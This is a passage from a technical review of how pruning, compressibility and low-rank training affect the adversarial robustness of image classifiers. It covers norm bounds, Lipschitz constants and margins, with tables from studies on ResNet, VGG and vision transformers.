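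The overall pattern of connections seems to predict robustness less well. In *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks*, Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021) built MNIST classifiers from 100 random graphs, with 50,000 to 91,000 weights each, and attacked them with FGSM and an attack that changes a single pixel. Denser graphs tended to be less robust, but the correlations were weak. The networks were all sparse and differed in size, so the study does not isolate the effect of connectivity.

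### How far the result applies to pruned networks

Timpl and colleagues used natural training, which leaves networks with little robustness. They plot the attack results without stating the perturbation budget, which makes it hard to judge how large or useful the gains are. Their VGG and ResNet networks started at a width of 16 instead of the usual 64, so most layers had about a sixteenth of the usual weights. Golubeva and colleagues found that widening helps narrow networks most, so full-sized networks may gain less.

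A random mask chosen before training is also quite different from ordinary pruning. Timpl and colleagues came closer to ordinary pruning when they trained wide networks and then removed the smallest weights, without retraining. Under weight noise, VGG11 improved slightly and then declined sooner than with a random mask. The single-layer network did not improve, and on CIFAR-10 it got slightly worse. They report no adversarial attacks on these networks.

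Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, also trained networks with fixed random masks, but kept the width fixed, so the weight count fell as sparsity rose. On CIFAR-10, mild sparsity made the large ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 clearly more robust to FGSM at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, masked versions of smaller networks such as ResNet-18 did not match their dense originals. This fits the idea that large networks have capacity to spare, though FGSM is a weak test. With the same number of weights, a sparse Wide ResNet-50 was about two points more accurate on clean ImageNet images than a dense ResNet-50, but it needed twice the computation. Liu and colleagues plotted robustness against computation rather than weight count, so they did not repeat the fixed-count test for robustness.

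No published study appears to have repeated that test with adversarial training, although several come close. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarially trained sparse versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 reached robust accuracy up to 0.6 points above the dense networks. The architecture stayed the same, so the sparser networks also had fewer weights. *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling* (2021) describes a method that moves connections during adversarial training while keeping their number fixed. The resulting networks outperformed ones that robustness-aware methods had pruned from dense networks. This shows that a robust sparse network doesn't have to start out dense, but the comparison was between training methods rather than widths.

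Studies of dense networks give mixed support to the capacity explanation. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that larger networks were more robust under an attack checked for known failures, even when extra weights no longer improved clean accuracy. *RobArch* (2023) compares designs under fixed parameter budgets and derives 18 guidelines for improving robustness. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, under adversarial training, narrowing the deeper layers or using fewer of them improved robustness up to a limit, consistent with the earlier point about shrinking a network's last stage.

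## The view that compressible networks are fragile in themselves

Barsbey and colleagues argue that training a network to be easy to compress makes it fragile even if nobody prunes it. Such training often adds a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, and it leaves most of the network's total weight in a few neurons or directions. They argue that an attacker can exploit this concentration.

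### A measure of compressibility

Few trained weights are exactly zero, so counting zeros says little about how easily a network will compress. Barsbey and colleagues instead measure how well the largest entries of a list stand in for the whole list. Let θ_k be the list θ with every entry except the k largest (in absolute value) set to zero. Then θ is (q, k, ε)-compressible if

‖θ − θ_k‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ ε

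where ‖·‖_q is the ℓq norm. With q = 1, the left-hand side is the share of the total absolute value that the k largest entries leave out. In the list (10, 2, 1, 1), the two largest entries hold 12 of the total of 14, so ε is 2/14, or about 0.14.

The list (6, 6, 1, 1) has the same ε as the first list for k = 2, but its two largest entries are equal. To capture this difference, they define the spread β so that the kth largest entry is 1 − β times the largest. The spread is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

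For neuron compressibility, the list contains the sum of the absolute weights in each row of a layer's weight matrix. Each row belongs to one neuron, so if a few rows dominate, an engineer can remove the other neurons with little effect. For spectral compressibility, the list contains the matrix's singular values. If a few dominate, a low-rank matrix (one with few nonzero singular values) can replace the original and takes less memory. A network can be highly compressible in either sense even when none of its weights are zero.

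### Why concentration creates a weak direction

Doubling every weight in a matrix doubles its spectral norm but leaves ε and β unchanged, so compressibility alone cannot determine how much a layer stretches its input. Barsbey and colleagues therefore separate shape from scale. For an h × h matrix W whose singular values satisfy the definition exactly, with q = 1, they prove

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

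where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. At a fixed Frobenius norm, the right-hand side grows as fewer singular values carry the weight and as those few become less equal.

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the norm itself rises. The paper's appendix adds a lower bound that comes closer to doing so:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F

The reason is easiest to see when exactly k singular values are nonzero. Their squares add up to ‖W‖_F², so the largest is at least ‖W‖_F/√k. For a fixed Frobenius norm, this minimum grows as k shrinks, so a matrix with fewer nonzero singular values must stretch some direction by a larger factor.

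Consider two 100 × 100 matrices with the same Frobenius norm.

| | Even matrix | Concentrated matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 100 equal to 1 | one just under 10, and 99 equal to 0.01 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| ε for k = 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Spectral norm | 1 | about 10 |

The even matrix turns any perturbation of length 0.1 into an output of length 0.1. The concentrated matrix can stretch the same perturbation to a length of about 1.0, but only if the perturbation points along the dominant singular direction. For a perturbation in a random direction, the root-mean-square output length is 0.1 for both matrices, because it depends only on the Frobenius norm. Concentration therefore changes the effect of typical random noise very little, but it lets an attacker who can search for the worst direction produce an output about ten times as long.

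With k = 1, the lower and upper bounds on the concentrated matrix's spectral norm are 4.3 and 91. The upper bound is useless because the spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, which is 10. The lower bound shows that the matrix's maximum stretch is more than four times that of the even matrix.

Barsbey and colleagues bound a whole network by multiplying the bounds for its layers and correcting for how well the layers' dominant directions line up. If one layer stretches a perturbation into a direction that the next layer barely responds to, the stretching does not compound. They tested the bound on small networks that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. It was about ten times the actual increase in loss under attack, but the two rose together as the networks became more compressible. The theory leaves out margins, which also affect robustness, so the case for this view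 rests mainly on experiments.

### Networks trained to be compressible

In the simplest experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 400 neurons and a penalty on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. After every training step they rescaled the hidden layer to the same Frobenius norm, so the penalty could change the relative sizes of the singular values but not the layer's overall scale. Networks trained with a stronger penalty kept their clean accuracy under heavier compression, but their robust accuracy fell sharply.

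The attacks also worked as the theory predicts. As the penalty grew, the perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and changed the hidden layer's output by a larger fraction. In similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, attacks on the ordinary network used all of the first 20 singular directions, while attacks on the compressible one concentrated on a few. On one image, PGD settled on a dominant direction within six steps, while NES, which uses only the network's outputs, needed about 200 steps to find the weak directions.

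They then trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons on CIFAR-10, again at a fixed Frobenius norm. They concentrated the weight in a few neurons with group lasso, a penalty on the sum of the rows' lengths that drives whole rows towards zero. They concentrated the singular values by building each layer from low-rank factors. Both methods lowered robust accuracy and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, so a drop in clean accuracy does not explain the result.

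ResNet18 behaved similarly under ordinary weight decay and a version of the row penalty that ignores scale, as did VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a Wide ResNet on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The main attack was the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, but the ResNet18 results also held under the full ensemble and Square Attack alone. For naturally trained networks, the attack budgets were 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.125 in ℓ2, a quarter of the usual ones, because larger budgets would have left almost no robust accuracy to compare.

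Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, show the effect most clearly. Barsbey and colleagues took a ViT and a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned the ViT on CIFAR-10 and the Swin Transformer on SVHN, both with a row penalty.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean accuracy | ViT, robust accuracy | Swin, clean accuracy | Swin, robust accuracy |
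|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

At the strongest penalty, the Swin Transformer loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy but 30 points of robust accuracy. Even the weakest penalties lower both models' accuracy by one to three points, so neither shows an initial gain. The paper reports the same pattern for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after further training on captioned photographs.

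Adversarial training made both networks more robust but did not close the gap between compressible and ordinary ones. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary ResNet18 and a compressible one for ten epochs each, varying the share of adversarial examples. Changing that share shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy in both networks, but the compressible one had a worse trade-off at every share. Adversarial training from the start, at the full budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, gave the same ordering.

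The weakness also carried over to a new task. ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-100 with different strengths of the row penalty, then only a new output layer was trained for CIFAR-10. The stronger the penalty during training on CIFAR-100, the less robust the network was on CIFAR-10.

### One perturbation for many images

If a network is sensitive to the same few directions whatever the input, a single perturbation might work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such perturbations exist for leading image classifiers of the time, and that a perturbation made for one network often fools others. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built universal perturbations from the singular vectors of hidden layers' Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a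 layer's output responds to small changes in the input. Using 64 images, they found perturbations that fooled networks on more than 60% of a set of 50,000.

Barsbey and colleagues used this to separate the effect of concentration from that of size. In one series of fully connected networks, they fixed the Frobenius norm at a higher value for each successive network and applied no row penalty. In another, they kept the norm the same throughout and raised the penalty. Both series became more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, which tailor a perturbation to each image, but only the penalised networks became more vulnerable to universal attacks. The results for ResNet18 were qualitatively the same.

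They also ran the test in reverse by training ResNet18 against universal perturbations. This produced a much smaller spread β among the dominant terms than ordinary adversarial training did. Together, these results are the best evidence that concentration has an effect beyond that of larger weights alone.

### Pruning a compressible network

Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet18s, one with a strong row penalty and one without, then pruned increasing shares of the filters in every layer. The penalised network never reached the clean or robust accuracy of the unpruned ordinary network. But as pruning increased, both kinds of accuracy fell quickly in the ordinary network and considerably less in the penalised one. Someone who needs a very small network may therefore do better with a compressible one, even though it is less robust before pruning.

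They also tried the more usual order, adversarially training a ResNet18 without any penalty, then pruning its filters and retraining it. Robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as pruning increased, even when the retraining used adversarial examples. Wang, Ding and colleagues found a similar result for filter pruning on MNIST. The ResNet18 result supports the concentration view less strongly than the fixed-norm experiments do, because removing filters also reduces the network's capacity, which could cause the same drop.

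The theory suggested two changes that reduced the damage. The first penalizes the variance of the largest 5% of filter norms in each layer, which lowers the spread without making the network more compressible. The second sets the number of filters in each layer so that every layer loses the same share ε of its total, instead of the same share of its filters. In a network with a mild row penalty, these changes preserved far more accuracy under pruning. Some existing methods may already do something similar. Grouped kernel pruning, a structured method that involves no adversarial training, produced smaller ℓ∞ operator norms than ordinary filter pruning, although its designers did not aim for this.

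### Low-rank training

In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023), Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues had earlier found a related weakness in networks that are low-rank throughout training. They measure each weight matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one. A network's condition number limits the percentage change in its output for a given percentage change in its input, so it is a relative version of the Lipschitz constant. In a LeNet-5 with 80% fewer parameters, the condition numbers of the low-rank layers grew drastically during training, while those of the full network grew moderately. They suggest that the singular values grow to make up for the missing parameters.

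Their remedy pulls the singular values into a narrow band around their root mean square after each update. The table shows its effect for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.006 (about 1.5/255).

| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
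| Condition number at most 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Condition number at most 1.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| Condition number exactly 1 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Condition number exactly 1 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

Plain low-rank training lowers accuracy under attack by 8 to 14 points, and controlling the singular values recovers much of the loss or reverses it. This fits the bound on the spectral norm. Setting all k nonzero singular values to their root mean square keeps the Frobenius norm the same and lowers the spectral norm to ‖W‖_F/√k, the smallest value possible for that rank and Frobenius norm. A low-rank network is therefore less vulnerable if its remaining singular values are about equal.

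But the condition number can't be the whole explanation. At 50% compression, the networks with a condition number of exactly 1 did about ten points worse than those allowed up to 1.1. The condition number also ignores singular values of zero. Setting the 99 small singular values of the concentrated matrix above to zero would lower its condition number from about 1,000 to 1 but leave its spectral norm at about 10.

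*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) replaces the strict band with a penalty on unequal singular values, which lets each layer's rank change during training. In one VGG16 layer, low-rank training without the penalty raised the largest singular value from 1.86 to 2.78. On CIFAR-10, a VGG11 with about 95% fewer parameters scored 21.6% under an ℓ2 version of FGSM without the penalty and 30.8% with it, while the full network scored 31.8%. The penalty recovered a much smaller share of the loss for a vision transformer on aerial photographs. The transformer's score fell from 89.7% to 62.5% without the penalty and to 69.9% with it.

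Both studies rely heavily on one-step attacks, and the choice of attack can reverse the result. Under an attack that Schotthöfer and colleagues call Mixup, plain low-rank VGG networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the full networks.

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) had reached the opposite conclusion about low rank in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They found that adversarial training tends to produce weight matrices that are both low-rank and sparse, and that penalties on the nuclear norm and on nonzero weights made networks significantly more robust, though not as robust as adversarial training did. The two results need not conflict, because these penalties can shrink a network's weights as well as concentrate them, whereas Barsbey and colleagues held the norm fixed when they used the nuclear norm. *Truth or Backpropaganda?*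 (2019) tested the link by pushing ranks up or down late in training, and found that neither low rank nor robustness implies the other.

### Removing single weights

Guo and colleagues removed individual weights, whereas the theory of Barsbey and colleagues mainly concerns whole neurons and singular directions. Individual weights do enter their bound for ℓ∞ attacks, but sparsity there works in the network's favour:

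‖W‖_∞ ≤ (1 − ε_ν)/(1 − β_ν) · (√(h·k_r) + h·ε_r)/k_ν · ‖W‖_F

Here ‖W‖_∞ is the ℓ∞ operator norm. The symbols with ν describe how the total weight is distributed among the rows, k_ν of which are dominant, and the symbols with r describe how each row's weight is distributed among its entries. The bound rises with fewer dominant rows but falls with fewer dominant weights within each row.

As with linear classifiers, how much an ℓ∞ attack can change a row's output depends on the sum of the absolute values of the row's entries. For a row with an ℓ2 norm of 1, that sum is 10 if the row has 100 nonzero entries of equal size and 2 if it has four. The bound for ℓ2 attacks has no such term.

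To test this in practice, they added a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which encourages scattered zeros, to their two-group MNIST networks. This penalty could offset the harm from the row penalty under ℓ∞ attacks, but it did not help in this way in the spectral case. Guo and colleagues' linear classifiers differed between the two norms in the same way, but their deep networks were also more robust to ℓ2 attacks, which the concentration view does not explain.

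Heavy pruning may erase the distinction between scattered and structured zeros. In the LeNet-300-100 example at 99% sparsity, removing single weights uniformly at random disconnected most of the neurons in the second hidden layer from the output. Unstructured pruning could therefore help robustness at first by thinning each row, then harm it later by leaving only a few rows that matter. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) instead attributes the later harm to ill-conditioned weight matrices.

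### When norms shrink as weights concentrate

Ordinary group lasso changes both the scale and the shape of a weight matrix. It shortens all the rows, which lowers the Frobenius norm, and drives the weaker rows to zero, which concentrates the remaining norm in fewer rows. Barsbey and colleagues describe these two effects as a tug-of-war. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary penalty, robustness rose at very low penalty strengths, then fell as the penalty grew.

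A calculation shows how the two effects can produce a turning point. If a layer's weight matrix W has k nonzero rows of equal length, each row has length ‖W‖_F/√k, and a longer row amplifies its input more.

| Stage | Frobenius norm | Nonzero rows | Length of each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Mild penalty | 8 | 80 | 0.89 |
| Strong penalty | 6 | 20 | 1.34 |

The Frobenius norm falls throughout, but the rows first shorten and then lengthen. The calculation leaves out the margins, which usually shrink along with the weights, so smaller norms can improve robustness only if the margins shrink less than the norms do. In the experiment that raised the Frobenius norm without a row penalty, networks with larger norms were less robust, which suggests that scale matters once training has adapted to it.

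Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a similar effect. Small networks at first became more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the higher rate began to concentrate weight in a few rows. This happened without a penalty, so the training procedure itself can also produce this kind of turning point.

The two opposing effects do not account for every early gain in robustness. ResNet18 and the Wide ResNet also became slightly more robust at first under the penalty that ignores scale, while VGG16 did not. It is also uncertain whether they shaped Guo and colleagues' curves, because magnitude pruning removes small weights wherever they are instead of shortening whole rows.

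## Whether pruning lowers weight norms and the Lipschitz constant

When moderate pruning improves robustness, the usual explanation is that deleting weights lowers the norms of the layers. Smaller norms lower the network's Lipschitz constant L, which widens the safe radius, margin/L. This argument works for some linear classifiers but is much weaker for deep networks, because retraining can restore the norms and pruning also changes the margins.

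### The linear case

Take a two-class linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x. As explained earlier, an attacker with a budget of ε can change this score by at most ε‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and by at most ε‖w‖₂ under ℓ2. Flipping the prediction takes a change of |w·x|, so the distances to the decision boundary are

ℓ∞ distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖₁

ℓ2 distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖₂

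Guo and colleagues average over the data. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the classifier has accuracy t on each. The average ℓ2 distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, is then exactly

(t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the correctly classified inputs in each class. For a given t and given means, this is largest when w points along μ₊ − μ₋. Nothing in the formula favours zeros, and pruning may well turn w away from the best direction.

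For ℓ∞ attacks, they prove that accuracy under FGSM is at most the same expression with ε‖w‖₁ in place of ‖w‖₂. A smaller ‖w‖₁ raises this upper bound but does not guarantee higher accuracy.

Pruning also changes the score w·x. If the score is positive, deleting weight i lowers it by wᵢxᵢ and lowers ‖w‖₁ by |wᵢ|. The ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary then grows only if xᵢ, multiplied by the sign of wᵢ, is smaller than the current distance. For example, if w = (3, 1) and x = (1, 0.2), the score is 3.2, the ℓ∞ distance is 3.2/4 = 0.80 and the ℓ2 distance is 3.2/√10 ≈ 1.01. Deleting the second weight makes both distances 1, so the ℓ∞ distance grows by 25% and the ℓ2 distance shrinks by about 1%. Guo and colleagues measured a similar pattern in their linear classifiers. With the same w but x = (1, 1), the deletion leaves the ℓ∞ distance at 1 and cuts the ℓ2 distance from 1.26 to 1.

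### The theorem for ReLU networks

For deep networks, Guo and colleagues start from a bound on the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between the predicted class's score and that of another class k:

L ≤ ‖w_y − w_k‖ · max over x′ near x of ∏ⱼ ( ‖Dⱼ(x′)‖ · ‖Wⱼ‖ )

Here w_y and w_k are the output weights for the two classes, and Wⱼ is the weight matrix of hidden layer j. Dⱼ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 for neurons in layer j that are active at x′ and 0 for the rest. Its norm is 1 if any neuron in the layer is active and 0 otherwise.

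They then suppose that a random mask deletes each weight of layer j with probability αⱼ, independently of all the others, and prove that the average of L over such masks satisfies

average L ≤ c · (1 − η(α₁, …, α_{d−1}; x))

For ℓ2 attacks, c is ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ times the product of the Frobenius norms of the dense hidden layers. The function η increases with every αⱼ, so making any layer sparser lowers the bound.

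This theorem is a weak basis for expecting pruned networks to be robust. It assumes that the mask is independent of the weights, but magnitude pruning chooses the mask based on their size. It also holds the dense weights in c fixed, so it does not cover retraining. Finally, it gives only an upper bound on L, so L could rise while the bound falls.

In the proof, the constant c already bounds L for any mask that leaves the last hidden layer active, and η measures the chance that every neuron in that layer is inactive. If they are all inactive, the network gives the same scores to all nearby inputs, so L is zero, but the network is useless. A neuron counts as inactive only if each of its incoming weights is either deleted or attached to an inactive neuron. In LeNet-300-100, 30,000 weights lead into the last hidden layer. At 90% sparsity, the chance that a random mask deletes them all is 0.9^30,000,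 or about 10^−1373. Inactive neurons in the layer before raise the chance slightly, but the guaranteed reduction in L is still far too small to explain any measured gain.

A larger reduction is easy to derive for random pruning. A mask that deletes each weight with probability α keeps an average fraction 1 − α of a layer's squared Frobenius norm, so the layer's average norm is at most √(1 − α) times the original. At 90% sparsity in two hidden layers, the bound on L falls tenfold. But the scores shrink too. In the same network without its ReLUs, the expected score differences are multiplied by 1 − α for each pruned layer, so they fall a hundredfold over two layers. The margin then falls faster than the bound on L, and the guaranteed radius gets smaller.

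Wang, Liao and colleagues prove a similar bound, a product of layer norms. They interpret it to mean that weights closer to zero make a network more robust, which follows if the margins do not shrink. They also interpret it by setting p = 0 in their formula, so that the norm counts nonzero weights. Their theorem does not support this second interpretation, because it covers only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, for which the norms depend on the sizes of the weights.

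### How deleting a weight can raise a norm

Setting a matrix entry to zero never raises the Frobenius norm or the ℓ∞ operator norm, because both depend only on the entries' absolute values. It can raise the spectral norm, because a negative entry may have been cancelling part of the output. For example, replacing the −1 with 0 in the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) raises its spectral norm from about 1.41 to 1.62.

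| Norm | Rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ operator | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Spectral | 1.41 | 1.62 |

The dense matrix turns the input (0.85, 0.53), which has length 1, into (1.38, 0.32). Pruning the −1 changes the second output from 0.32 to 0.85 and raises the output's length from 1.41 to 1.62.

The increase can be much greater in large matrices. In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) consider an n × n matrix whose entries are drawn uniformly at random between −c/√n and c/√n. Its spectral norm is of order c. Deleting the negative entries, about half of the total, raises the norm to order c√n. For n = 1,000, the norm rises from about 1.2c to about 7.9c. This happens because the remaining entries are all positive, so when the input values share a sign, their contributions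 to each output add up instead of partly cancelling.

Magnitude pruning ignores signs, so it is unlikely to produce such an extreme mask. El Cheairi and colleagues say their own pruning algorithm is also unlikely to produce one. They still assume nothing about the spectral norms of pruned layers, and instead cap the length of each pruned layer's output in their compressed network.

### How much magnitude pruning shrinks a layer

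The drop in norm can be calculated for weights that follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Magnitude pruning deletes every weight within t standard deviations of zero, where t depends on the sparsity. The share of the squared Frobenius norm that survives is

2 · [ t·φ(t) + 1 − Φ(t) ]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. At 90% sparsity, t is 1.645 and the share is 0.44, so the norm falls to √0.44, or 66% of its original value. The table shows the reductions before any retraining.

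| Weight sparsity | Frobenius norm, magnitude pruning | Frobenius norm, random pruning | Sum of absolute weights, magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4% | −29% | −20% |
| 90% | −34% | −68% | −74% |
| 99% | −71% | −90% | −96% |

If a layer's weights are normally distributed, the smaller half accounts for only 7% of the squared norm, so moderate magnitude pruning barely changes the Frobenius norm. The change is even smaller if trained weights have heavier tails, with more of the total in a few large weights. Pruning lowers the sum of absolute weights much faster, and this sum limits how much an ℓ∞ attack can change a linear layer's output. If pruning improves robustness by lowering weight norms, the gain should therefore be larger under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks.

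The effect of pruning compounds with depth. In *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) analysed the spectral norm of the Jacobian in wide ReLU networks with random, untrained weights. This norm is the most the network can amplify a small change to a given input. Randomly pruning L layers to sparsity s multiplies it by about (1 − s)^(L/2), so pruning ten layers to 90% sparsity reduces it about 100,000-fold.

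This reduction does not make the network more robust. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant only rescales the scores and leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged. Dadoun and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite width, multiplying the surviving weights by 1/√(1 − s) restores the Jacobian's norm to its value in the dense network. Pruning therefore lowers the norm in these networks only by reducing the overall scale.

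Magnitude pruning needs a smaller correction than random pruning because it keeps the larger weights. For normally distributed weights at 90% sparsity, the factor is about 1.5 instead of 3.2. When Dadoun and colleagues applied the random-pruning factor to magnitude-pruned networks, the Jacobian's norm was still unstable as depth increased. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, that factor stopped working even for random pruning at 99% sparsity, where each neuron has fewer than three incoming weights on average.

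### Why retraining and margins matter

Pruning usually raises the training loss, and retraining lowers it again. The usual classification loss falls as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows, and larger weights can widen that gap. Retraining can therefore enlarge the surviving weights until the layers' norms match or exceed their original values. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this limits their theorem about control policies, which relies on a reduction in norms that pruning guarantees but retraining can undo.

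Weight norms can also change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Suppose two consecutive layers each have the 2×2 identity matrix, diag(1, 1), as their weights. Rescaling the first neuron between them this way gives diag(10, 1) and diag(0.1, 1), which raises the product of the spectral norms from 1 to 10.

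The rescaling also affects which weights magnitude pruning removes, since the 0.1 is now the smallest nonzero weight. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) tests this by randomly rescaling a trained convolutional network before pruning it. With magnitude pruning, clean accuracy after retraining dropped sharply. With a pruning rule based on whole paths through the network, which rescaling does not affect, accuracy was the same as without rescaling. Comparing raw weight norms across differently trained networks is therefore unreliable.

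Even an accurate Lipschitz constant indicates robustness only in combination with the margin. Suppose a dense network has a margin of 3 and a constant of 6 at some image, which gives a safe radius of 3/6 = 0.5. Pruning lowers the margin to 1.6 and the constant to 4, so the radius falls to 0.4. Retraining then raises them to 4.2 and 7, and the radius grows to 0.6. Across these three networks the radius rises with the constant, although a higher constant would shrink the radius if the margin stayed fixed.

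The Lipschitz constant should also be measured locally, because an attacker can only reach inputs within the perturbation budget. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) relates the largest gradient over those inputs to perturbation stability, which is whether the output changes under attack. It relates that gradient to robustness only through stability.

Bounds based on weights alone can even be misleading about robustness. For networks with normally distributed weights, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* derives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows with width and exponentially with depth. By this bound, larger networks should be less robust, but the paper also notes that adversarial training needs larger networks.

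### Measurements on pruned networks

One experiment on a deep network fits the prediction that pruning helps more against ℓ∞ attacks. Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (*On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, 2022) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and pruned it with eight methods, applied before, during or after training. Almost all the methods improved accuracy under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget, but not with an ℓ2 budget. Guo and colleagues' deep networks, however, gained robustness under both norms. Accuracy under attack is also only indirect evidence about weight norms, because it depends on the margins too. And since FGSM is a weak attack, part of the gain may not be real.

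The product of the layers' norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant as much for pruned networks as for dense ones. In *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020), an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons kept its clean accuracy after magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity and retraining. For the score of the digit 8, sampling gave a lower bound of 84.2 on the Lipschitz constant, and the best upper bound was 88.3. The product of the norms gave an upper bound of 691.5, about eight times too large. A 34% change in a layer's norm is small compared with that error. The paper gives no figures for the dense network, so it does not show whether pruning raised or lowered the constant.

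Wang and colleagues measured robustness more directly, using the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. For each correctly classified image, the ratio margin/L is a lower bound on the size of that perturbation, so if pruning reliably raised the ratio, the size should usually grow. In their adversarially retrained CIFAR-10 networks, pruning's effect on the average size depended on the architecture.

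| Network | Dense distance | Pruned networks with a larger distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.519 | 5 of 11 |
| VGG16 | 3.471 | 0 of 12 |
| DenseNet-BC | 1.109 | 7 of 8 |

The distances also did not follow sparsity closely. When Wang and colleagues pruned VGG16 by magnitude across the whole network, the distance fell to 1.630 at 30% sparsity and rose back to 2.501 at 90%. They estimated the distances on a single batch of images, so some of this variation may be noise.

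In *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020) pruned networks before training and measured how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the weights change. In a small convolutional network, the average Lipschitz constant of this gradient rose from 0.57 with no pruning to 0.72 at 50% sparsity, 0.81 at 70% and 1.76 at 90%. In ResNet-8, it rose from 3.87 to 11.18 over the same range. This helps explain why the 90% sparse networks needed about two to four times as many training steps. Because this constant measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, it does not show how far the output moves when an attacker changes the input.

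### Ill-conditioned weight matrices

Weight norms keep falling as pruning continues, so even if they explain the early gain in robustness, something else must explain the later collapse. In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues propose that the cause is the condition number, κ(W) = σ_max/σ_min. This is the largest singular value of the weight matrix divided by the smallest, and unlike Savostianova and colleagues, they use the smallest even when it is zero. Heavy pruning can leave a matrix with a row or column of zeros, which can make the smallest singular value zero and κ infinite. Feng, Lin and colleagues argue that this effect eventually outweighs the benefit of a lower Lipschitz constant.

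Their argument starts from a standard inequality for a linear map y = Wx:

(1/κ(W)) · ‖δx‖/‖x‖ ≤ ‖δy‖/‖y‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δx‖/‖x‖

This is the limit on percentage changes described earlier. From it they derive

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W)

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of a difference between two scores. They conclude that as pruning shrinks ‖W‖, κ must rise sharply.

A rise in κ would follow only if L stayed the same while ‖W‖ shrank. For a linear map, L can never exceed 2‖W‖, so the left-hand side of the inequality is at most 1, while the condition number of any matrix is at least 1. The inequality therefore holds for every matrix, pruned or not, and does not imply that κ rises. The proof also treats the whole network as a single matrix, which leaves out the ReLUs and the separate layers.

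Simple matrices show that κ and the Lipschitz constant can be unrelated.

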